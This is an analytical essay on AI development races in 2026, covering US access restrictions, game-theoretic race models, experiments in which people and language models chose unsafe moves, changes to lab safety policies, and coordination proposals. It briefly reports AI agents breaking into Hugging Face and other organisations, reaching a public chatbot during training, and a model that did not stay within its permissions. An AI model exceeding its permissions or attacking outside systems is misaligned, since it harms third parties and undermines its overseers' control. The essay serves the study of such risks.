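In June 2026, the US government intervened in developers' decisions about access. According to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, the White House asked OpenAI to delay the general launch of GPT-5.6, which would instead be released in stages. A similar directive had forced Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Mythos returned for limited use after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress". By September, Anthropic was selling a new public version of Fable.

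David Sacks, Donald Trump's former adviser on AI, objected that America was in a global race and could abandon its pro-innovation strategy only "at our peril". Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, said that competition between the labs had driven their rapid progress. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the restrictions "hugely bearish" for investors. Critics could also point out that Chinese developers faced no such limits. Axios reported that two security evaluations had found Chinese systems as good as the best American ones at cybersecurity.

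The case for the restrictions rested on national security. Anthropic had itself urged stronger safeguards for more capable models. Dan Shipper, head of the AI subscription service Every, thought it was important for the government to be involved, as long as it balanced safety with broad access. Several people objected mainly to how the government decided. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supported clear regulation but found it hard to build a business around "a moving target". The start-up founder Siméon Campos warned that labs might game any benchmarks the rules relied on.

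The two sides were mostly talking about different races. A delay that applies to both OpenAI and Anthropic can ease the competition between them, because each can test its model without losing customers to the other. But the delay doesn't apply to Chinese developers, so it narrows the American lead over them. The finding on cybersecurity weakens both arguments. If a Chinese system is already as good at attacking computers as an American one, holding back the American system prevents less harm, but American developers also have less of a lead to lose.

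### When wider access calms the race

Each level of access combines these effects differently:

| Access | Narrowing of leads | Value of being first | Rivals' view of progress | Pressure to release | Shared flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed (0) | small, through leaks and departing staff | high if internal use pays | poor | low | few |
| Paper only (1) | depends on the detail | slightly reduced | good on what the paper covers | low to moderate | some, from shared methods |
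| Hosted, selected users | small | raised by early partners | partial | moderate | few |
| Hosted, public (2–3) | moderate, through distillation | high if customers stay | good for released models | high | some |
| Gated download (4) | large for approved rivals, or for all after a leak | reduced | good | high | many |
| Open download (5–6) | large for anyone with enough chips | much reduced for that model | very good | high | many |

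The balance depends mainly on how far a release narrows leads and how far it reduces the value of being first. In the basic model with public information, a release lowers the risk only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it narrows the gap. In the earlier case, the loser got nothing, and the risk rose from 60% to 80% when the gap fell from 0.4 to 0.2. If the same release also raised the loser's payoff to half the winner's, the risk would return to 60%. If it raised the payoff to three quarters of the winner's, the risk would fall to 20%.

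New competitors make it harder to keep the race safe. When teams know nothing about each other's capabilities, safety depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams. If free access to a model increases the number of teams from two to five, enmity has to fall from 1 to 0.4 to keep the risk the same.

Decisiveness (m), or how reliably the higher score wins, also matters, especially if a release brings rivals exactly level. If the higher score always wins, two level teams that know they are level take no precautions, even for a modest prize. If luck also affects who wins, each team chooses a safety level of 2/(em), capped at 1. When the loser gets nothing (e = 1) and a lead of 0.1 wins 73% of the time (m = 10), safety is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80%. Both teams take every precaution when the loser gets half (e = 0.5) and the same lead wins 60% of the time (m = 4).

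Wider access therefore intensifies the race where one developer will end up with nearly everything and a small lead decides which one, and eases it where several developers expect to share the market and customers don't all move to whichever model is slightly better. The market of late 2026 looks more like the second case, at least for models a few months behind the frontier. A model that could greatly speed up AI research might be different, because publishing it would bring many developers close together just when a few weeks' lead could be worth years of ordinary progress.

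## Whether competitors do cut safety

In race models, competitors drop a precaution when doing so helps them win. Researchers have tested this assumption with people and language models in a simple race game. The conduct of AI companies up to late 2026 is a more realistic but less controlled test.

### People in a race game

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, each participant ran an imaginary company in a race against one other company. In every round, both players chose either safe development, which moved their company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. An unsafe move also immediately earned 2.4 units against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for a safe move. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who went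 furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the player's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk that the researchers set at 10%, 60% or 90%. Each player could see the other's moves, progress and accumulated risk.

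The researchers recruited 471 people online, and their main analysis covers 338 of them. From the second round on, 64% of moves were unsafe when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% when it was either 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they were not. They had also expected a player's general appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict unsafe play, but it did not.

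When the maximum risk is 10%, two players who always play unsafe expect to gain slightly more than two who always play safe, so unsafe play is not a mistake. When it is 90%, two who always play unsafe expect to gain far less, yet the players still chose unsafe moves more than half the time, as one would see in a race to the bottom.

The drop from 64% to 56% is weak evidence that people respond to risk. The researchers added the 10% group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. In the analysis that controls for nationality, age and sex, the risk level has no statistically significant effect.

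### Copying a rival and falling behind

A rival's last move predicted behaviour better. Among players whose own last move was safe, the odds of an unsafe move (its probability divided by that of a safe move) were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe. That would raise a 45% chance of playing unsafe to 60%. The analysis the researchers planned in advance allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. In that analysis, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, just short of conventional statistical significance. Part of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs in which both players were reckless from the start.

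The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is less robust. If both players had just played safe, being half a step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about 16%. This result is statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). After making an unsafe move themselves, however, players were more likely to play unsafe again if they were further ahead. The researchers looked for both effects only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm them.

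The experiment also can't show how much competition increased unsafe play, because every participant had one rival and the same prize to win. Apart from the prize, unsafe moves earned more in each round, so some participants might have chosen them even without a rival. A version with a single player, or with a prize that both players share equally, would separate the two motives.

### Language models in the same game

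Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the game against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, 17% of GPT-5-nano's moves were unsafe, compared with 22% of Claude Sonnet 5's, 33% of Claude Opus 5's and 54% of GPT-5.4-nano's. The share was 56% for people and ranged from 73% to 83% for three Gemini models.

The models also reacted differently to risk. The table gives the percentage of unsafe moves at each maximum risk. The evolutionary model is a computer simulation in which successful strategies spread through a population by imitation.

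| Maximum risk | People | Evolutionary model | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0 | 99.2 | 100.0 | 57.7 | 12.3 |
| 60% | 55.8 | 98.0 | 72.3 | 49.6 | 15.1 |
| 90% | 56.4 | 1.9 | 53.9 | 56.7 | 14.5 |

Claude Opus 5 came closest to the sharp switch in the simulation. It played unsafe on almost every move at the lowest risk and on almost none at the highest. GPT-5-nano was cautious at every risk level, even at 10%, where caution costs a pair money.

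Players with similar averages can play very differently. Pham and colleagues grouped the sequences of moves and found eleven common patterns. People's sequences included all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two. GPT-5.4-nano had nearly the same average as people, but more than half of its sequences fitted none of the patterns.

Language models may not understand such a game well. Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven they compared with people. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time, and the expected payoff only 17% of the time. When the researchers retold the game as different stories with the same rules, the model's share of unsafe moves ranged from zero to about a third. The newer models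 may understand the game much better, but their moves alone are not enough to show that they do.

Telling a model that its company's executive loved risk, rather than avoided it, raised the rate of unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. If companies ever let AI agents decide how much testing to do, the agents' instructions may therefore matter more than the choice of model.

### From players to companies

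These games are most useful for testing whether a mechanism in a race model can occur when people make the choices. They make it plausible that one competitor's recklessness encourages another's, and they are evidence against the simulation's prediction that people will turn cautious once the risk is high enough.

The experimental results can't be used to estimate how often companies cut safety. Players knew the exact risk and had a few pounds at stake, while a company has to guess the risk and may lose its whole business, which should make companies more careful. But an unsafe move endangered only the player's own earnings, and an AI company can impose much of the damage on people outside the race. Players also saw every move their rival made, whereas a company may learn of a rival's shortcut months later or never.

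Evidence from companies has a different weakness, because nobody can observe how they would have acted in 2026 without competition. A company's decision supports the claim that competition reduces safety only if the company weakened a real precaution and did so because of its rivals.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes this as a commitment to pause development and deployment if adequate safeguards were not ready before a model reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

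Competition was one of Anthropic's stated reasons. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". In the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

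The company also gave reasons that would apply without a race. In a post announcing the new policy, Anthropic (2026) said it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove the risk was high. Some of the safeguards for more capable models also seemed impossible for one company to build. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help.

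These explanations are hard to separate. If a safeguard was impossible, the old policy would have required Anthropic to stop until it became possible, and the main drawback of stopping is that rivals would continue. Competition therefore probably influenced the decision even where the immediate problem was technical.

The change is weaker evidence that Anthropic cut an actual precaution. It kept the safeguards it introduced in May 2025 against misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons, and it promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. There is no public evidence of a model that the old policy would have stopped and the new one let through. Anthropic gave up a restriction on its future conduct, so the effect on safety depends on what it does when that restriction would have applied.

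Anthropic also lost some of its ability to make believable promises. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. But Anthropic could always rewrite the policy, so a rival that had slowed down because it trusted the 2023 pledge would have had no remedy in 2026.

Rivals may copy precautions as well as shortcuts. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to its policy within months of the first version in September 2023, and that some companies later added similar filters against biological weapons. However, Anthropic has an interest in taking credit for this, and public or political pressure could have produced the same frameworks.

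### Clauses about competitors

Version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, makes some of Anthropic's commitments depend on its rivals:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
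| There is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The first two commitments apply only to a "highly capable" model. Anthropic describes this roughly as one that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that had helped double the pace of AI progress.

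The table leaves out the most dangerous case in the basic race model, a close race against a rival whose safeguards are weak or unknown. In that case, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause. When all teams in the model know each other's capabilities, the leader likewise becomes more careful as its lead grows. Under the clause, Anthropic would behave this way even if it cared a great deal about safety, because it expects to achieve little by stopping alone.

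Applying the commitments also requires information that rivals may withhold, and Anthropic admits that it will often be unable to tell which situation it is in. Another company could have an unreleased model that removes Anthropic's lead without Anthropic knowing, and a rival with excellent safeguards would have to reveal enough about them to convince Anthropic.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, explicitly allowed the company to lower its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to judge that this would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face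 breach* that the company was revising the framework, so this wording may no longer apply.

Neither company has publicly reported using its clause to justify weaker safeguards. A company that writes such a clause has thought about racing, and a rival can read the clause as a warning that recklessness will spread. An optimist could equally see it as a reason for rivals to behave well, since a developer that weakens its safeguards can no longer expect others to stay careful.

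### Time for testing

The most direct report of a cut concerns OpenAI. In *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (April 2025), the Financial Times reported that testers had six months to test GPT-4, while some testers of the later o3 had less than a week. Its sources blamed pressure to release new models quickly and stay ahead of competitors. OpenAI answered that automated tests had made its work more efficient.

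Both explanations may be true. Automation can shorten a test without making it worse, and o3 resembled earlier models that testers already knew. But some dangerous abilities appear only after people have spent weeks learning to use a model, and automation speeds that up less. To judge whether safety fell, one would need to give testers more time with the same model and count the serious problems they found in the extra time.

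In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. It then lengthened the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six. It argued that the shorter interval had led to rushed testing and left too little time to improve the methods.

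Longer intervals between assessments let a model improve more before it is tested again, but better tests shrink the elicitation gap. Competition may have contributed to the rush by speeding up development, although Anthropic did not mention it. Counting testing days would make the longer interval look like a cut even if the assessments found more.

A company can also narrow a requirement without changing its testing. In May 2025, the same month it activated stronger protections for its models, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers its security had to stop. It argued that these models did not justify protection against such insiders because misuse through ordinary access was the more likely danger. That may be correct, but the timing meant Anthropic had less to do to meet its own standard. It is not known what Anthropic saved or whether rivals influenced the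 decision.

### OpenAI's pauses

Several companies slowed down in 2026 although their rivals could gain from it. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. The visible setback was small. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra six days after that hold ended, and the model it began training on 28 August soon produced its Navier–Stokes result.

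In September OpenAI paused again, this time suspending the training and evaluation of its most capable models. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) links the decision to a series of security incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, later acknowledged that the pause had set the company back against its competitors, but they did not say by how much.

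The company also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its permissions, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for a new model. Leads in this market are short, so a delay of that length could use up much of a developer's time in front.

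These decisions count against the simplest account of the race, in which a developer never gives up speed for safety. But OpenAI had strong selfish reasons to make them. An agent that attacks other companies exposes its maker to lawsuits and frightens customers, and a model that exceeds its permissions is a defective product. The pauses are much weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do if the danger fell mainly on outsiders and it had not yet been embarrassed by an accident.

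Its new monitoring is a more lasting sacrifice. Constantin estimates that it requires about 20% more computing, so a rival without such monitoring can do roughly a fifth more work on the same chips.

### Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic announced on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some riskier training environments for several weeks. A month earlier it had disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. The obvious explanation is again that the company wanted to prevent another breach. It released Claude Fable 5.1 the day after the announcement, so the halt did not stop it from selling new models. While the tests were halted, Anthropic also learned less about what its models could do, which was bad for safety.

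InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic separately delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and described the delay as unrelated to any security incident. If the purpose was caution, this is better evidence of restraint than a pause after a breach. But a company can also postpone training because chips arrive late or a design needs more work, and Anthropic has not shown what it would otherwise have done in those weeks.

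Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. The claim rests on his word, and it supported his implied argument that the industry did not need a general slowdown, because it offered an example of a company restraining itself. Poor performance could also have caused a delay. Without the test results and the original launch date, outsiders can't tell what Meta gave up.

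Aidan Gomez, who heads the AI company Cohere, argues that the leading companies' calls for stricter safety standards could preserve their lead by letting them write the rules for everyone else, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). That motive could explain why a leader would support rules that bind all developers, but it explains a pause by one company less well, because smaller rivals can use that time to catch up.

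The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April is better evidence of restraint than the pauses that followed accidents. Anthropic gave up about two months of public sales of a finished model because its skills could help attackers as well as defenders. Limited computing capacity may also have made a small release convenient, and the early partners gave Anthropic customers and publicity. Still, a company that put speed first would probably have sold the model more widely.

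## What could weaken the race

A company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals, so most proposals for weakening the race try to change the position of every developer at once. They target four things:

- the cost of harm, by making developers pay for damage they cause;
- the prize, by reducing what the winner gains over the others;
- the number of rivals;
- verification, so that each developer can check whether the others are holding back.

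### Making developers pay for harm

A developer that releases a dangerous model keeps the profit, while other people suffer much of the damage. Choi and colleagues use their timing model to work out how much of that damage the firm should pay for. They set the firm's one-period profit from a safe product at 1 and measure the other amounts relative to it. Customers get a further benefit C, an unsafe product does harm D to society, and the firm is liable for L.

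A safe product is then worth 1 + C to society and 1 to the firm, while an unsafe one costs society D and the firm L. The firm weighs the risk as society would if its loss bears the same proportion to its gain:

**L = D / (1 + C)**

Suppose D is 10 and C is 1, so L is 5, and one period of testing would reveal any danger. Society then gains from a release without testing only if the product has less than a one in six chance (about 17%) of being unsafe. A firm with a liability of 5 has the same threshold. If it had to pay for all the harm (L = 10), it would test anything with a risk above 9%, because it would bear the whole loss but get only half the benefit. With a liability of 1, it would skip testing at any risk up to 50%.

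The rule works for a firm without competitors, but two firms may still race. Suppose there is a 20% chance that both firms' products are unsafe, both are safe otherwise, and both periods count equally. With L = 5, a firm that releases early and alone expects 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2 in the first period, so the two firms together do best by waiting. But the firm that releases first also gets a larger share of the later market. If it keeps a share k, its expected gain from that larger share is 0.8 × (k − ½).

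At k = 0.8 this gain is 0.24, which exceeds the loss of 0.2, so each firm releases early whatever the other does. Each ends up with 0.3 instead of 0.4, and the net benefit to society falls from 1.6 to 1.2. At k = 0.6, with the same liability of 5, the gain is only 0.08 and both firms wait.

The rule fails at k = 0.8 because it balances harm against benefit for the industry as a whole. A firm that arrives first takes customers from its rival, which is a gain for the firm but not for society, and the formula leaves this gain out. A higher liability could offset it. In this example, both firms would be certain to wait at k = 0.8 if L were above 6.4. But to set that figure, a court or legislature would have to know both the first-mover advantage and the risk. The same liability would also make a firm without competitors too cautious.

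Choi and colleagues instead recommend reducing the first-mover advantage, such as through public support for open-weight models, which give customers cheaper alternatives. They also want academic researchers to have more computing and data, so that AI systems become less alike. These aims can conflict. Many developers may build on the same open-weight model, and in the timing model, similar products make early release more likely. Where fear of missing out drives the race, they see a case for direct rules on risky releases, such as the EU's AI Act. The EU has since postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

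Liability also stops working when the harm is very large, because a penalty above everything the firm owns adds no further deterrent. If D were 1,000 and C were 1, the firm would have to pay 500 times its profit for one period. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that a catastrophe that would hit every competitor doesn't affect any competitor's decision about when to deploy, so making it worse deters nobody. A liability payment does affect that decision, because only the firm that caused the harm pays it. Liability is therefore better suited to accidents that the firm and the courts would survive, such as a break-in by an AI agent, than to a loss of control that ruins everyone.

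### Shrinking the prize

How much a smaller prize would help depends on how much of the hurry comes from rivalry. Gan estimates this for the three labs racing through the dangerous period in his scenario. He asks how much an extra month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard (the monthly rates of catastrophe added up over the whole period) before a lab will accept it. His answer is

**required reduction = N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π**

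where N is the number of labs and r is the monthly discount rate, which measures impatience. The number κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the winner's prize as a share of the industry's total value. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the required reduction has these parts:

| Source | Formula | Size (% a month) |
|---|---|---|
| Impatience | r | 0.25 |
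| Ignoring danger to the other labs | (N − 1)·r | 0.50 |
| Contest for the prize | κ·(N − 1)·π | 7.50 |
| Total | | 8.25 |

A rule that bound all three labs would leave only the first part, because no lab could get ahead and the industry would take all of the danger into account. The labs would then accept a month of delay if it cut the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25%, whereas a racing lab requires a cut 33 times as large.

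The contest in this calibration is far from winner-takes-all. A lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three are level. Half of the industry's value is not at stake. The race is still fast because each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds, and so gives three times too much weight to every advantage of speed.

Gan chose κ to reproduce the labs' assumed pace, so the contest's 7.5% is whatever the other two parts leave unexplained, not something he measured. The calculation does show that impatience and ignored danger alone, which together come to 0.75%, could not make labs race that fast in his scenario.

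The contest's importance also depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction that a common rule achieves. If each lab first has to take into account all the danger it creates, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39% of the total reduction. The two shares average 65%, but that average falls to 44% if racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%.

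Halving either κ or the prize's share of industry value lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 49%. Rules that made it easier for customers to switch suppliers would reduce κ, since a late developer could still attract them.

Sharing profits would reduce the prize. A windfall clause, the subject of *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, is a developer's promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. In the basic race model, its effect depends on who gets the money. If the winner gives a third of its prize to the loser, the loser ends up with half as much as the winner. Two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability then take every precaution (at μ = 1). A gift to charity does less, unless the loser cares about the charity's work.

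Gan finds that complete openness would remove the contest. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would move all of them closer to danger. The labs would slow to the same pace as under a common rule. Bostrom reached a more pessimistic conclusion because he assumed that open developers would still differ in computing power and could pull ahead of one another. Gan concedes that real openness falls short of this ideal, since releases come late, labs keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

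### Fewer developers

In Gan's calibration, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that the race is riskier with more firms. They divide a fixed pool of resources among the firms, while Gan gives each new lab its own computing power. Because the models agree despite this difference, the result is less likely to depend on one modelling choice, though neither model is evidence about actual companies.

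Co-author Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain (UChicago Harris, 2026). In a small industry, extra resources can make firms safer, so restricting their computing power may backfire. The researchers also see a role for a public project that puts safety before speed and encourages private competitors to be more careful.

If one firm makes a believable commitment to caution, its rivals could slow down too. In Gan's model, this depends on the size of the prize. When one lab slows slightly, the others follow only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value that each lab keeps whether it wins or loses, where N is the number of labs. That condition always holds for two labs, but with three the prize must be more than three times as large, and with five more than fifteen times. A commitment by one firm is therefore more likely to slow a race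 between two firms than one among many.

Market concentration carries risks that these race models mostly leave out. If banks, hospitals and security services all rely on a few models, a flaw in one model can disrupt them at the same time. Choi and colleagues cite this danger from the International AI Safety Report and also worry that a few companies in a commercial race will decide what the whole field studies. A dominant developer would have less reason to keep prices low, and customers who distrusted its safety would have no alternative.

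Merging the leading Western developers into one project could also intensify the race between countries. *Should there be just one western AGI project* points out that if governments justified the merger by the need to beat China, it might become politically harder to slow down at a critical moment, even with a larger lead. A single project would probably be harder to steal from, but China might put more effort into doing so.

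A merger is also a weak remedy compared with a common limit on speed, which would still leave customers with three suppliers. Even a rule that delayed Gan's three labs by no more than 12 months would lower the chance of catastrophe to 47%, slightly below the 53% for two labs racing freely. The best common limit would lower it to about 6% if labs keep using 5% of their computing for safety, and to 4.1% if they use 25%.

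### What a cheat could gain

A common limit gives each lab a strong reason to cheat. Suppose Gan's three labs agree to the slow pace and one of them secretly returns to full speed. By his formulas, it finishes in 18 months instead of 69, and its chance of winning rises from 33% to 96%. Its expected payoff rises by about 40%, even though the overall chance of catastrophe rises from 6% to about 40%. The other labs would probably notice long before the end, so a real cheat could expect to gain less, but the example shows why an unenforced promise would be hard to keep.

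Labs could check each other's compliance with an agreement only if someone could see how each lab divided its chips between research and serving customers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are often inaccurate. An inspector who examined only public models would also miss the internal ones.

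An agreement could let developers move at different speeds. In the pacing arrangement that Fudenberg and Koh study, the lagging firm keeps racing, while the leader may go a certain distance beyond what safety knowledge supports and then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. This gives the lagging firm a reason to take part, but inspectors would have to know who is ahead and how far safety research has come. Faster safety research would not remove the need for an agreement. Fudenberg and Koh find that both firms racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety knowledge advances almost as fast as the firms can.

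### Amodei's proposals

The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that in June 2026 Amodei called for compulsory tests of AI models by qualified outsiders. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up those dangers. A government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed unacceptable risk. Amodei compared this to the inspections aircraft must pass before entering service.

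A law requiring developers to submit models for testing before release would bind Anthropic and its competitors, and a company that ignored it could lose the right to sell its model. A developer might still use a dangerous model internally for months before submitting it, unless the tests also covered models it had no immediate plan to release. Bueno de Mesquita argues that a company can support industry-wide rules out of self-interest without wanting to shut out smaller rivals, because shared limits relieve the pressure on it to give up safety.

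PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes a US executive order of 2 June that invited developers to submit certain frontier models for voluntary government review before release. A company that declined could release on schedule without sharing its model with the government.

Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026).

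Evaluators who work inside a company could see models that the public and competitors cannot. If they are allowed to report what they find, they could tell a rival whether the company has a secret lead. The firms that Fudenberg and Koh describe need this information before they can trust each other. But a promise to give evaluators access binds only the companies that make it, and evaluators cannot control the speed of development unless somebody gives them that power. A company that later restricted their access would regain its secrecy but damage its reputation. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February, which shows that a company can abandon a voluntary commitment when it becomes inconvenient.

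### The White House accord

On 29 September Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Gan describes four layers of control that each company is to set up:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended;
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
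- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, though it says that turning the steps into law may make sense later. It doesn't require companies to publish their audits, so a rival may learn that an audit took place but not what it found.

It also sets no limit on speed, and Gan concludes that it will not slow the race. If the audits led every lab to raise safety's share of its computing to 25%, the labs in his model would also raise capability research from 50% to 75%, leaving less for customers. This faster research is partly why the chance of catastrophe stays above one half despite the extra safety work. If audits made safety research more productive instead, the labs would race faster and lose 26% to 34% of the improvement. Turning the four layers into law would not change this, because each lab would still choose its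 own speed.

Gan's model may underrate the audits because it has no way for a bad result to stop a particular release. OpenAI had already shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests, and an outside auditor or independent committee could make such decisions more common. OpenAI released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, seven weeks after the accord's signing. That one launch shows little about the accord's effect, since nothing in the text would have required OpenAI to wait.

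| Measure | Whom it binds | What outsiders could check | What a defector risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review under the June executive order | developers that volunteer | certain models before release | no penalty for declining |
| Amodei's compulsory tests (proposed) | developers covered by the law | four kinds of danger | a blocked or withdrawn model |
| Evaluators inside companies | Anthropic and OpenAI, by their own promise | potentially internal models too | its reputation |
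| White House accord | six signatories, by their own promise | safety controls, through an auditor | its reputation |
| Common limit on research (hypothetical) | every lab | how each lab uses its computing | whatever penalty the rule sets |

The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Gan notes that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, since competitors could also use them to discuss prices. He thinks the law can distinguish standards for safety and research speed from agreements on prices or output, but he does not claim that an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

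None of these measures binds Chinese developers. In September Trump declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and a government with that view is unlikely to slow its own companies while a foreign rival continues. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If that is right, the US would give up less by slowing down than opponents of restraint fear, and speeding up could prompt China to start racing.
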